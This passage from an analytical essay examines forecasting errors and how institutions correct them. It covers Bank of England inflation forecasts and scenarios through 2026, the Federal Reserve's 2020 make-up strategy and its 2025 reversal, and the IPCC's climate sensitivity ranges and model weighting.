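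The Bank does not know whether this was a temporary response to a very large shock or a structural break in how Britain sets wages and prices. It has only five three-year-ahead errors since August 2021 to judge from, all from overlapping periods. Bank research on forecasts from 2011 to 2024 suggests that the problems began earlier. It found signs that the Bank had underestimated how strongly wages and low unemployment push up inflation, and how quickly and strongly higher interest rates bring it down.

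### What it excuses that nobody did better

If every available method missed the surge, the comparison supports the conclusion that the Bank's staff were not unusually incompetent and that replacing them with outside forecasters would not have helped.

But it can't show that the miss was unavoidable. Staff gave the larger statistical model and COMPASS the same energy and interest rate assumptions that the Bank had used, so both inherited the Bank's largest input error. Outside forecasters read the same data and much of the same research. They probably shared the Bank's belief that the public would go on expecting low inflation, so their agreement with the Bank is weak evidence that the belief was sound.

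The evaluation also leaves out the fan charts, so it doesn't address whether the Bank's uncertainty bands were wide enough. That question is at least as important as whether its central forecast beat other central forecasts. A forecasting body can be at fault for being too sure that nothing like a war would happen, even if nobody could have predicted the war itself. The peak error was about 14 times the typical one-year-ahead error of 2015–19, and bands based on those calm years would have implied that inflation near 11% was practically impossible.

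The Bank's strongest reply comes from its chief economist, Huw Pill, who argues in the foreword that people should judge the committee on whether it sets good policy, and that forecasts are only a means to that end. This is a fair defence of the interest rate assumption, which exists to help explain policy. It is a weaker defence of the wage and unemployment forecasts, because a committee that misjudges those will find it hard to set good policy.

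The European Central Bank (ECB) had the same problem and published a diagnosis sooner. In spring 2022, while euro area inflation was still rising, its staff wrote in the *Economic Bulletin* that energy price assumptions explained most of their recent errors. The ECB did not commission a public outside review like Bernanke's. It had also published scenarios in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its main projection for inflation that year was 5.1%, with 5.9% in an adverse scenario and 7.1% in a severe one. Actual inflation was 8.4%, so the ECB's range was too narrow even with the scenarios.

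### The critics' case

In Aikman and Barwell's collection, several contributors were more surprised by the state of the Bank than by the review. Chris Giles of the *Financial Times* asked how the Bank's managers had let the modelling get into "such a mess". The econometricians David Hendry and John Muellbauer wondered why a central bank needed such basic advice on data and models. Rob Wood of Pantheon Macroeconomics called for closer scrutiny by Parliament. The Bank has responded to this criticism mainly through practical changes, and its published code and revised model are improvements.

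The argument over fan charts and scenarios is more evenly balanced. Unlike a shaded band, a scenario can describe the effects of a particular event, such as workers demanding large pay rises. But the number of possible scenarios is enormous, and Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, called the choice among them "even more ad hoc than the fan chart". Aikman raised the problem of accountability, since outsiders can count over many years how often inflation fell inside each band of a fan chart, but have no obvious way to score a scenario that has no probability attached. Ben Nabarro of Citi worried that scenarios would let committee members "duck" difficult strategic questions.

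Contributors also disagreed about interest rates. Many wanted the committee to publish the path it expected, or a chart of each member's expectations like the Federal Reserve's, so that the forecast would no longer depend on a path the committee might not believe in. But Adrian Pagan, an Australian econometrician, warned that people in his country had treated such a path as a promise and made decisions based on it. Peter Westaway pointed out that today's exchange rate and share prices already reflect the interest rates that markets expect, so a forecaster who assumes a different path has to work out how those prices would jump when people learned of it.

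*Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (Aikman and Barwell, 2026), the journal version of the collection, again lists the interest rate path and staff ownership among the matters Bernanke did not address. The most basic objection came from an unnamed economist, who thought the committee had misjudged the economy and the effects of its own bond purchases, and would have made the same decisions however it presented the forecast. Better models of wages and prices might have made a difference.

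### The energy shock of 2026

The new process had its first serious test within weeks of the evaluation. On 4 February 2026 the committee voted five to four to keep Bank Rate at 3.75%, with the minority voting for a cut. In its *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* (2026), the Bank of England expected inflation to fall to around the 2% target from April. Then the Hormuz crisis pushed energy prices up sharply.

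The Bank of England's April 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* contained three scenarios and no central projection. The scenarios differed mainly in how high energy prices would go and how strong the second-round effects would be. The July report included a central projection again, with one scenario on either side.

| Edition | Case | Second-round effects from the shock | Peak inflation | Inflation after three years |
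|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | A | None | 3.6%, end of 2026 | 1.7% |
| April | B | Modest | 3.7%, end of 2026 | 2.0% |
| April | C | Strong | 6.2%, early 2027 | 2.6% |
| July | Milder | None | 3.0%, end of 2026 | 1.7% |
| July | Central | Moderate | 3.2%, end of 2026 | 1.9% |
| July | Adverse | Strong | 4.5%, mid-2027 | 2.4% |

Leaving out the central projection in April was defensible, because the committee did not know how long the war would last and a single path would have looked more certain than it was. Individual members explained in the minutes how they were taking account of the scenarios, but readers still needed a reference point. investingLive's *A slew of BOE officials are speaking including BOE head Bailey* (2026), a piece for financial traders, labelled the scenarios mild, moderate and severe and summarised only the middle one, Scenario B.

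Other coverage began with the worst case. Kelso (2026), in *Bank of England sounds warning of interest rate hikes ahead*, opened with inflation of 6.2% and interest rates of 5.25%, though he quickly added that these were not a forecast. The Bank did not model any case that combined the two figures. Inflation peaks at 6.2% in Scenario C if Bank Rate follows the market path, which rises only to 4.2%. The 5.25% comes from a separate exercise in which the committee responds more strongly and inflation peaks lower. Some economists in Aikman and Barwell's collection had urged the Bank to build the committee's likely response into each scenario, which would have prevented this confusion.

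Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026) reports a calmer reaction in financial markets, where traders slightly reduced the number of rate rises they expected that year.

The scenarios also drew criticism for their internal logic. According to Traders Union's *Bank of England oil shock forecasts face credibility questions*, the *Financial Times* ran the April energy prices through the Bank's own published estimates of how oil affects the economy and got very different results. The growth figures do look surprisingly alike, with annual growth in mid-2027 at 0.8% in Scenarios A and B and 0.5% in Scenario C, despite the much larger shock in C. This is partly because the Bank assumed unusually cautious household spending in Scenario A, which lowers growth in the mildest case.

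### The scenarios against the outturns

Inflation was 2.6% in June, 0.4 percentage points below what the Bank had expected in April and lower than in any of the three scenarios. Food, rather than energy, accounted for the largest part of the surprise, but price rises slowed across a wide range of goods and services.

The next miss was in the other direction. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) puts inflation in September at 3.5%, already higher than the peak in July's central projection. The committee raised Bank Rate to 4% and said it expected inflation of around 5% by the middle of 2027. Resolution Foundation's *Bank pushes up inflation peak to 4.9 per cent* gives the Bank's forecast peak as 4.9%. In about three months, the Bank's expected path for inflation had risen above the peak of July's adverse scenario.

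This time the cause was mostly energy prices, which had risen a lot since July. Nobody could reasonably expect the Bank to predict the course of a war. It had also warned in July that the risks were towards higher inflation, and that an outcome as bad as April's Scenario C remained possible.

The Bank's choice of range is harder to defend. Between the two editions, the price of oil fell from about $100 a barrel to $78, and the Bank lowered the highest inflation peak in its published cases from 6.2% to 4.5%. That was too large a cut. Oil had already swung between about $70 and well over $110 since the war began, so a few weeks of lower prices were weak evidence that the danger had passed. Staff had compared the spread of the July scenarios with a statistical benchmark, which was a sensible answer to Goodhart's complaint but did not prevent this mistake.

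In both editions, the scenarios also paired expensive energy with strong second-round effects and cheaper energy with weak ones. The Bank had reason to pair them, since people are more likely to demand higher pay when prices rise a lot. In November, however, it reported very expensive energy but only limited evidence of second-round effects, a combination missing from all six cases. Those effects can take a year or more to appear, so the strong effects in the adverse cases may still occur.

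The inflation peak also remains uncertain. In late November the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told MPs that it would be lower than forecast if oil and gas prices held, but that interest rates could rise if energy prices rebounded (Ingham, 2026, *Inflation peak could be lower if energy prices hold, says Bailey*).

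## Changing the policy rule to offset past errors, at the Federal Reserve

For most of the 2010s, officials at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, forecast that inflation would soon return to 2%, but it kept falling short. In August 2020, the Fed changed the rule that links its forecasts to its interest rate decisions so that policy would counteract the error. Within a year, inflation was far above 2%.

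Congress requires the Fed to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and since 2012 the Fed has defined stable prices as 2% inflation. Up to 19 policymakers submit projections four times a year, and the Fed publishes the medians. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, June 16–17, 2026* (2026) explain that each participant assumes the Fed will follow the policy he or she thinks appropriate. A participant who expects that policy to bring inflation to 2% will almost always project about 2% for the last year shown. The long-range figures are therefore partly statements of intent, so they give poor warning of a lasting miss.

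### The misses of the 2010s

Inflation averaged about 1.4% a year from 2012 to 2019. In December 2018, after inflation had finally come close to 2%, the Fed's median projection for 2019 was 1.9%, but actual inflation was about 1.5%. In the speech announcing the new strategy, *New Economic Challenges and the Fed's Monetary Policy Review*, Jerome Powell (2020), the Fed's chair at the time, acknowledged that forecasts had "routinely showed a return to 2 percent inflation" that never lasted.

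Unemployment was also lower than forecast. In January 2012 most participants expected a rate between 6.7% and 7.6% at the end of 2014, but the actual rate was 5.7%. In December 2015 the median projection for the end of 2018 was 4.7%, but the actual rate was 3.8%.

The two errors had a common source. Fed officials forecast inflation partly from the natural rate of unemployment, the lowest rate the economy can sustain without pushing inflation up. When unemployment fell below their estimate, they expected inflation to rise. It barely did, so they lowered the estimate, from 5.5% in 2012 to 4.1% in 2020. Powell also thought inflation had become less sensitive to unemployment, which economists call a flatter Phillips curve.

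In December 2015 the Fed began raising interest rates with unemployment at 5.0%, close to its estimate of the natural rate, although inflation was well below target. If the natural rate was nearer 4%, the Fed was restraining an economy that still had room to grow.

### The strategy of August 2020

The Fed reviewed its strategy over a year and a half, with a research conference and 15 public events. It then revised the strategy in response to three things officials had got wrong.

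| What officials had expected | What happened | Change in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation would return to 2% | It stayed lower | Aim for inflation that averages 2% over time |
| Inflation would rise once unemployment fell below its natural rate | It barely rose | Respond to "shortfalls" of employment, not "deviations" |
| Interest rates would normally settle around 4.25% | The estimate fell to 2.5% | Give more weight to the risk of running out of room to cut |

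The change in the third row explains much of the change in the first. A central bank that normally sets its rate at 2.5% can cut by only 2.5 percentage points in a recession before the rate reaches zero. If people also come to expect inflation below 2%, normal interest rates fall further and leave less room to cut.

Under average inflation targeting, after a period of low inflation, the Fed would aim for inflation "moderately above 2 percent for some time". If inflation had run at 1.5% for four years, for example, the Fed might aim for 2.5% over the next four. Economists call this a make-up strategy.

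Powell said that the Fed would not tie itself to a formula for the average, and the amount of inflation to make up depended heavily on the starting date. By the end of 2019, prices were nearly 5% lower than they would have been with 2% inflation every year since 2012. Making that up in four years would have required inflation of about 3.2% a year. If the Fed started counting in August 2020, it had almost nothing to make up. At the end of 2021, with inflation above 5%, prices were still below the path counted from 2012 but well above the path counted from 2020, so nobody could use the strategy to judge whether the overshoot had gone far enough.

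The make-up promise also applied only to low inflation, since the Fed did not say it would aim below 2% after high inflation. Suppose inflation is equally likely to spend four years half a point below target or half a point above it. After a low spell, the Fed aims for 2.5% for the next four years, and the eight-year average is 2%. After a high spell, it aims for 2%, and the average is 2.25%. Over many such spells, inflation averages about 2.1%. It averages exactly 2% only if every miss is below target, as nearly all had been in the 2010s.

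A standard formula for setting interest rates shows what the employment change did:

interest rate = r + π + 0.5 × (π − 2) + 2 × (u* − u)

In this rule, r is the normal interest rate after subtracting inflation, π is inflation, u is unemployment and u* is its natural rate. With u* at 4.1% and unemployment at 3.6%, the last term adds one percentage point. Under the shortfalls approach, that term counts only when unemployment is above u*, so here it adds nothing. The Fed could still respond to low unemployment if it saw signs of unwanted inflation. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Monetary Policy Strategy, Tools, and Communications* defends the change on the grounds that a strong labour market had not caused an unwanted rise in inflation during the previous expansion.

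But the Fed had already corrected much of this error by lowering its estimate of u*. Unemployment of 4.1% adds 2.8 percentage points to the formula's interest rate with the 2012 estimate of 5.5%, but nothing with the 2020 estimate. The shortfalls approach corrected for the same error a second time. This helped protect against the new estimate still being too high, but it weakened the Fed's response if the estimate was right or too low.

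### The forecasts of 2021 and 2022

The table shows the median projections of inflation over the four quarters of each year.

| Projection made in | Inflation in 2021 | Inflation in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| March 2021 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| June 2021 | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| September 2021 | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| December 2021 | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Outturn | 5.5–6% | 5.5–6% |

The outturns are ranges because statisticians later revised the data. Over the year, participants raised their forecast for 2021 by 3.5 percentage points but their forecast for 2022 by only 0.7, less than a fifth of the distance to the outturn. Like the IEA with solar power, they kept moving the starting point to match the latest data and barely changed the forecasts for later years. All four revisions for 2022 were upward, which is the usual sign of under-correction, though nobody in December 2021 could have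 been sure that Russia would invade Ukraine two months later.

Participants expected inflation of about 2% in the following year both when it was running at 1.5% and when it was running at 5%, so any over-correction was in the policy rule, not in the forecasts.

### Did the strategy delay the response?

The Fed kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, when inflation was above 6%. *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s* (Eggertsson and Kohn, 2023) examines how much the new strategy and the promises that followed it contributed to the delay. Kohn is a former vice chair of the Fed, and Eggertsson is an economist at Brown University who had previously worked on inflation that stayed too low.

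Eggertsson and Kohn conclude that both the strategy and the promises contributed to the surge. They argue that the strategy had an inflationary bias, which was a reaction to two decades of low inflation and did not suit the economy of the 2020s. In September 2020 the Fed had promised to hold its rate near zero until the labour market reached maximum employment and inflation had risen to 2% and was on track to exceed it moderately. High inflation alone therefore did not release the Fed from its promise. The Fed also wanted to finish buying bonds before it raised rates, which delayed the first increase by several more months.

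The belief that low unemployment was harmless may also have been wrong outside the conditions of the 2010s. In *It's Baaack*, Benigno and Eggertsson measure labour market tightness by job vacancies per unemployed person, and find that the Phillips curve can be flat when workers are plentiful and steep when they are scarce. In early 2022 there were about two vacancies for each unemployed person. The ratio had also been above one in 2018 and 2019 without a surge in inflation, so a tight labour market was not enough on its own to cause one.

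Defenders of the strategy blame the inflation on disrupted supply chains during the pandemic, higher spending on goods while factories and ports struggled, and the war in Ukraine, which raised energy and food prices. Powell (2025), in *Monetary policy and the Fed's framework review*, argued that the planned overshoot had proved irrelevant because the inflation that arrived was neither intended nor moderate. Early data also made the labour market look further from maximum employment than it was. The first estimate for August 2021 showed 235,000 new jobs, and later estimates more than doubled that figure.

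The economist Kenneth Rogoff takes a position between the two. In *The Fed Does Not Deserve All the Inflation Blame*, he gives the Fed a share of the blame but also points to political pressure and real uncertainty. He thinks the Fed would have raised rates sooner if it had had a stronger tool against falling prices. On that view, fear of interest rates getting stuck at zero would have caused part of the delay regardless of what the strategy document said.

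The Fed's June 2021 projections allow a rough test of whether mistaken forecasts explain its plan for low rates. The median participant expected 2.1% inflation and 3.8% unemployment at the end of 2022, with a natural unemployment rate of 4.0%. Taking r as 0.5%, the formula gives an interest rate of 3.05%, or 2.65% with the shortfalls approach, but the median participant expected to set it at 0.1%. Mistaken forecasts therefore can't fully explain the plan, since the formula gives much higher rates even with those forecasts. The shortfalls wording accounts for only 0.4 points of the difference. The make-up promise could account for much of the rest, but the Fed had long set rates below this formula. In December 2015, under the old strategy, the formula gave about 2.25% and the Fed chose a range of 0.25% to 0.5%.

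Other countries provide a second test. *Pandemic and War Inflation* (Lipińska, Martínez García and Schwartzman, 2025), a cross-country study that Fed economists prepared for the 2025 review, considers how far central banks' strategies shaped their responses. A simple way to compare countries is by the number of months between inflation first passing 3% and the first rise in interest rates.

| Central bank | Inflation passed 3% | First rate rise | Months | Make-up strategy? |
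|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | April 2021 | March 2022 | 11 | Yes |
| Bank of Canada | April 2021 | March 2022 | 11 | No |
| European Central Bank | September 2021 | July 2022 | 10 | In part |
| Bank of England | August 2021 | December 2021 | 4 | No |

Canada is the best evidence for the strategy's defenders, because its central bank waited just as long to raise rates without a make-up strategy. But it had also promised to hold rates until the economy had no spare capacity, so promises of this kind may have mattered more than averaging. The Bank of England had given looser guidance and raised rates much sooner, which suggests the long wait was not inevitable. The European Central Bank is a poor comparison for either side, because the strategy it adopted in July 2021 also allowed inflation to overshoot its target temporarily after a period of near-zero interest rates.

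Four central banks are too few to settle what caused the delay, but better evidence may come soon. The Fed usually publishes full transcripts of its meetings after about five years, so those for 2021 should appear in early 2027. If officials who already expected high inflation argued for waiting because of the strategy or the September 2020 promise, the critics are right about the cause of the delay. If nearly everyone wanted to wait because they expected inflation to fade, the forecasts were the main problem. Outsiders can't run this test on the Fed's charts, which do not show how each policymaker's economic forecasts affect his or her view of interest rates (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*).

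Even if the strategy caused the delay, it did not cause most of the inflation of 2021. Interest rates take several quarters to have their full effect, so raising them in September 2021 would mainly have lowered inflation from the middle of 2022. The Bank of England raised rates sooner than the Fed, and British inflation still peaked well above American inflation. The evidence supports the limited criticism that the new rule over-corrected for past errors and made the Fed slower to respond to a miss that had mostly other causes.

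### What the Fed removed in 2025

The Fed revised its strategy again in August 2025. Kitco's *Fed's Powell announces policy framework tweaks for changed economic landscape* (2025) reports Powell saying that the Fed had returned to flexible inflation targeting and "eliminated the 'makeup' strategy". It now aims for 2% inflation regardless of past inflation, while still taking employment into account. The new strategy also drops the emphasis on very low interest rates. The Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee announces approval of updates to its Statement* (2025) says the strategy should work "across a broad range of economic conditions".

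The new text also drops the word "shortfalls", but it still states that employment can run above the Fed's current estimate of its maximum without necessarily threatening price stability. American Banker's *Powell opens the door to interest rate cuts in September* (2025) reports Powell's view that people had misunderstood the old wording, and that the Fed would probably act early if a tight labour market put price stability at risk. Employ America's *2025 framework update reaction* (2025) defends the original wording as a proper answer to earlier failures and credits it with helping the rapid recovery from the 2020 recession. The Federal Reserve unanimously reaffirmed the new text, without changes, in January 2026.

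This revision was more careful than the one in 2020. The Fed kept the lesson that its estimate of the natural rate is unreliable, but dropped the assumption that the estimate would always err on the same side. It also avoided promising to aim below 2% in response to several years of high inflation, which would have repeated the earlier mistake in the opposite direction. But if interest rates fall to zero again, the Fed no longer has a standing promise of higher inflation later to keep expectations from falling.

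A rule fitted to one kind of error is vulnerable to the opposite kind because it weakens the response on one side. A forecasting body can check for this before adopting a rule by applying it to a period when the errors ran the other way. The Fed had such a period in the 1960s and 1970s, when inflation rose and officials reacted too slowly. In 2020 Powell treated that experience as the product of a steeper Phillips curve that had since flattened. If the curve steepens again whenever workers are scarce, the record of those decades was still relevant.

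### The dot plot under review

The Fed next changed how it publishes forecasts. Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell as chair in 2026, declined to submit projections in June, so the "dot plot", a chart of where each policymaker thinks interest rates should be, had 18 dots instead of 19. Warsh has long argued that publishing expected interest rates locks officials into a path even when the economy changes. The Fed's September 2020 promise illustrates that danger well, though it was a formal commitment and the dots are only individual opinions.

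Warsh encouraged his colleagues to keep submitting projections. Saphir reports that in June their median projection for inflation at the end of 2026 rose to 3.6%, from 2.7% three months earlier, after the Hormuz crisis pushed up energy prices. Nine participants expected to raise interest rates that year, eight to hold them and one to cut. The Federal Reserve's staff still expected inflation to fall to about 2% in 2028, after more than five years above target. By September the committee was removing what Warsh called "a dose of accommodation". According to EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026), 12 of the 18 participants then expected one more rate rise in 2026, four expected a larger increase and two expected none.

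Warsh also set up a task force to review the Fed's communications, including the dot plot. In November the Fed revised its 2027 calendar to include seven interest rate decisions and an October meeting on strategy alone, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Sets Seven Rate Votes for 2027, Reserves October for Strategy* (2026). The Chinese financial news site 金融界's *美联储审视点阵图，学者建议改用12个月滚动预测* (2026) reports that the new calendar no longer marks the March, June and September meetings as including projections. The Fed has not said whether it will stop publishing the projections.

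Jon Hilsenrath, a visiting scholar at Duke University, proposes keeping the Fed's projections but having each one cover the next 12 months instead of running to the end of a calendar year. He counted 39 important turning points in Fed policy since 2007, when the projections became quarterly, according to 金融界. About two-thirds came in the last months of the year, compared with 32% over roughly the previous two decades. He suspects that year-end projections start to look like promises as December approaches.

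A fixed 12-month horizon would make errors easier to compare from one edition to the next. But if the projections stopped there, outsiders would no longer see the forecasts for later years, where the Fed's habit of forecasting that inflation will return to 2% is easiest to see.

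## Weighting models by their match with observations, in climate assessments

The Fed replaces its projections every quarter, but the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, takes six to eight years to replace an assessment. Its last three reports on the physical science of climate change came out in 2007 (the fourth), 2013 (the fifth) and 2021 (the sixth). A poor judgement in one report can therefore stay in official use for most of a decade, but the delay also gives other scientists time to find the weaknesses in a striking new result before the IPCC builds it into its ranges.

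### How the IPCC writes a report

IPCC authors assess published studies in a process that the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* divides into scoping, drafting and review:

1. Scientists and government representatives draw up an outline, and governments approve it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected scientific leaders choose among them.
3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it.
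4. The authors write a second draft, and both experts and governments comment. The authors have to answer every comment.
5. Government delegates approve a short summary line by line, with authors present to defend the science, and accept the full report behind it.

Governments therefore have influence at both the start and the end of the process. De Pryck notes in *Governmental Approval* that the outline lets them define a report's mandate and suggest policy-relevant questions.

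The amount of work explains much of the delay. The 2021 volume drew on more than 14,000 studies, according to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* (2021), and reviewers sent over 40,000 comments on the 2007 volume about impacts. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) explains that modelling centres also run their shared set of climate simulations only every six to seven years.

Governments decide by consensus, which can add further delay. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree when to publish the seventh report, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many want all three volumes ready for a UN review of climate action that ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those who want the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions to come later. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four possible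 schedules. All four put the physical science volume in April or May 2028, but the date of the last volume ranges from September 2028 to July 2029. In December governments agreed on a budget for 2027 and put off the schedule until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

Review can still miss a plain mistake. The 2007 volume on impacts stated that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date taken from a conservation group's report rather than a scientific study. In 2010 the IPCC expressed regret and joined the UN in asking the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council called for stricter checks on sources from outside scientific journals and a clear way to correct finished reports. The IPCC rewrote its procedures in response (IPCC, 2011), and the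 later version (IPCC, 2018) includes a protocol for possible errors. Anyone can report one, the volume's leaders check it with the authors, and the IPCC publishes a correction if necessary. But the protocol covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. If new evidence makes a forecast look wrong, the IPCC needs a new assessment to change it.

### Climate sensitivity in three reports

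Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause once the oceans had fully warmed, which takes centuries. It is therefore larger than the short-run response that researchers used to test old climate models. The IPCC gives a "likely" range for it, which should have at least a two-in-three chance of containing the true value.

| Report | Likely range | Best estimate |
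|---|---|---|
| Fourth (2007) | 2°C to 4.5°C | About 3°C |
| Fifth (2013) | 1.5°C to 4.5°C | None |
| Sixth (2021) | 2.5°C to 4°C | 3°C |

The fifth report returned to the range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C that an American scientific committee had given in 1979. It also dropped the best estimate of about 3°C that the IPCC (2007) had given, because different kinds of evidence pointed to different values. The report's *Summary for Policymakers* gave this explanation only in a footnote. Making Science Public (2013), a blog, called the new lower limit "a small degree of good news" but suggested that the footnote might be more interesting.

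### The slow warming after 1998

From 1998 to 2012 the world warmed by about 0.05°C a decade, compared with 0.12°C a decade since 1951. Of 114 model simulations of those years, 111 showed faster warming than was observed. Starting in 1998 exaggerated the gap, because a strong El Niño, a temporary warming of the tropical Pacific, had made that year unusually hot.

The IPCC attributed the slowdown in roughly equal parts to reduced forcing, from volcanic eruptions and a weaker phase of the solar cycle, and to natural variability, which had cooled the surface, possibly by moving heat within the ocean. It had only medium confidence in this explanation and added that some models might overestimate the response to greenhouse gases. If the IPCC was right about the main causes, the miss came mostly from wrong inputs and chance, so the miss should have had little effect on estimates of long-run sensitivity.

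It had some effect anyway, through studies that calculate sensitivity from the warming so far:

sensitivity = 3.7 × warming ÷ (forcing − heat entering the oceans)

Rounded figures from the time are 0.85°C of warming, a forcing of 2.29 watts per square metre and ocean heat uptake of about 0.6 watts per square metre. They give a climate sensitivity of 1.9°C, just below the fourth report's likely range. Lewis and Curry (2015), in *The implications for climate sensitivity of AR5 forcing and heat uptake estimates*, calculated it more carefully from the fifth report's forcing data and got about 1.6°C.

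The slowdown accounts for only a little of this. If the world had kept warming at 0.12°C a decade after 1998, it would have been about 0.1°C warmer by 2012, and the formula would have given 2.1°C instead of 1.9°C. The result depends much more on the forcing, which the fifth report estimated at between 1.13 and 3.33 watts. The formula gives 5.9°C at the low end and 1.2°C at the high end.

Most of that uncertainty comes from aerosols, which cool the planet. The fifth report estimated their effect at −0.9 watts, and the sixth at −1.3. With the later figure, the formula gives 2.4°C, although the sixth report's higher estimates of greenhouse gas forcing offset part of the increase. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, describes a later analysis that attributed the lower limit partly to data from the slow years and estimated sensitivity at 2.5°C.

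The formula also assumes that the planet will respond to future warming as it has so far. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) reject this assumption in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the sixth report. Parts of the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean had warmed very little, and low clouds above cool water reflect a lot of sunlight. As those waters warm, the clouds should thin and let through more sunlight. Past warming is still good evidence against a very low sensitivity, but it can't rule out a high one on its own. The estimates based on it before 2013 were too low.

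### Did the fifth report over-correct?

The lower limit of the climate sensitivity range fell by half a degree in the fifth report and rose by a full degree in the sixth, as might happen after an over-correction. However, nobody can observe climate sensitivity directly, so the sixth report's range is a better-informed estimate, not an observed result. The fifth report's range also still contained 3°C, and its upper limit was unchanged. The fifth report mostly dealt with conflicting evidence by widening the range, which is better than choosing one kind of evidence and ignoring the rest. It over-corrected slightly by giving too much weight to a method that depended on a poorly known aerosol figure.

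In its 2013 assessment, the IPCC expected the average temperature of 2016–2035 to be 0.3°C to 0.7°C above that of 1986–2005. It set this range lower than the models' own, partly because many models had simulated too much warming since 1998. The first ten years of the period were about 0.6°C warmer than 1986–2005. If warming continues at 0.2°C a decade or slightly more, the full 20 years will average about 0.7°C above 1986–2005, at the top of the range.

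The outcome can fall outside a likely range one time in three, so one result near the edge proves little. But the authors moved their range away from what now looks like the outcome, and the unadjusted models would probably have done better. They had good reason to think the slowdown was mostly temporary, so they should have adjusted the near-term range less.

### Models that ran too hot

For the sixth report, the problem was with the models. In 2020, Mark Zelinka and colleagues examined 27 of the newest ones and found climate sensitivities from 1.8°C to 5.6°C. Ten were above 4.5°C, the top of the fifth report's likely range.

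Forster and colleagues trace some of the high sensitivity values to clouds outside the tropics, which modellers had changed to match satellite data better. The earlier cloud errors may have been offsetting other errors, as in the climate models of the 1970s. Some of the high-sensitivity models also reproduced recent warming and ancient climates less well than models with moderate sensitivity did.

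In earlier reports, the IPCC had based its warming projections mainly on the average and spread of all the models, with one vote for each. Had its authors done so again, the hot models would have pulled the projections up. They used a different procedure:

1. They estimated climate sensitivity from several lines of evidence: the physics of clouds and other processes, warming since the 19th century, ancient climates, and statistical links between sensitivity and things that scientists can observe. They did not count the models' own sensitivities as a separate line.
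2. They combined these into one assessed range, with a best estimate of 3°C.
3. They set a simple climate model to match that range and calculated the warming in each emissions scenario.
4. Separately, they took three studies that had adjusted the large models' projections according to how well each model reproduced recent warming.
5. They averaged the results of steps 3 and 4.

Cloud and process evidence alone leaves a wide range for climate sensitivity, which is why the IPCC needed several lines of evidence. Sensitivity equals the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide divided by the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. Forster and colleagues put the forcing at 3.93 watts per square metre and the heat loss at 1.16 watts per square metre per degree, which gives 3.4°C. But the heat loss could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.81, which gives a sensitivity of 2.2°C to 7.7°C.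 The upper end is so high because the forcing is divided by a small number. Evidence from the last ice age makes the highest values less likely, since a very sensitive planet should have cooled more than Earth did. With all the lines of evidence combined, the IPCC's "very likely" range, which should contain the true value nine times in ten, is 2°C to 5°C.

A simplified example shows how the adjustment in step 4 works. Suppose the world has recently warmed by 0.20°C a decade. Each model gets a weight that shrinks as its own recent warming moves away from that figure:

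weight = exp(−difference² ÷ (2 × tolerance²))

The tolerance is how large a mismatch the researcher is willing to put down to chance. Here it is 0.05°C a decade.

| Model | Recent warming per decade | Projected warming by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20°C | 2.5°C | 1.00 |
| B | 0.25°C | 3.0°C | 0.61 |
| C | 0.35°C | 4.5°C | 0.01 |

The simple average of the three projections is 3.3°C, but the weighted average is 2.7°C because model C gets very little weight. If the researcher doubles the tolerance to 0.10°C, model C's weight rises to 0.32 and the weighted average rises to 3.0°C. One of the three studies used broadly similar weights, and the other two used related statistical methods.

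For the highest emissions scenario, the sixth report projected 4.4°C of warming by 2081–2100 compared with the late 19th century, with a very likely range of 3.3°C to 5.7°C. A simple average of the models would have been about half a degree higher.

### Is the new range too narrow?

The range for that scenario is 2.4°C wide. The fifth report's range for a similar scenario was 2.2°C wide, but the IPCC called it only "likely", which left up to a one-in-three chance that actual warming would fall outside it. On a bell curve, the newer nine-in-ten range of 2.4°C corresponds to a two-in-three range of about 1.4°C. By that measure, the IPCC narrowed its projection by more than a third in eight years.

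Some of this confidence rests on overlapping evidence. Step 1 used observed warming to estimate climate sensitivity, and the studies in step 4 used it again to adjust the models. If three independent estimates each have a standard deviation of 1°C, their average has a standard deviation of 0.58°C. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.82°C, so treating overlapping evidence as independent makes a range too narrow. A formal calculation from 2020 gave a two-in-three chance that sensitivity is between 2.6°C and 3.9°C, but other reasonable assumptions widened the range to between 2.3°C and 4.5°C.

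Weighting models by recent warming could also repeat the fifth report's mistake. This method gives more weight to models that match a few decades of temperatures, and the cool eastern Pacific may have slowed warming in those decades. A model that simulates too much warming for that period could still be right about how much warming will follow once the eastern Pacific warms. James Hansen, whose 1988 projection was too warm, now argues for a climate sensitivity of about 4.5°C, above the IPCC's likely range.

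To avoid narrowing the range further, the IPCC averaged the two sets of projections in step 5 instead of treating them as independent evidence. Forster and colleagues have only medium confidence in the 5°C upper limit, and they keep the hottest models as a guide to unlikely but very damaging outcomes. Weighting was still better than a simple average, because the number of hot models in the collection depends on how many modelling centres there are and how much code they share, neither of which is evidence about the climate. The evidence against very low sensitivity is also much firmer than the evidence against very high sensitivity, so if the range is too narrow, its upper limit is probably too low.

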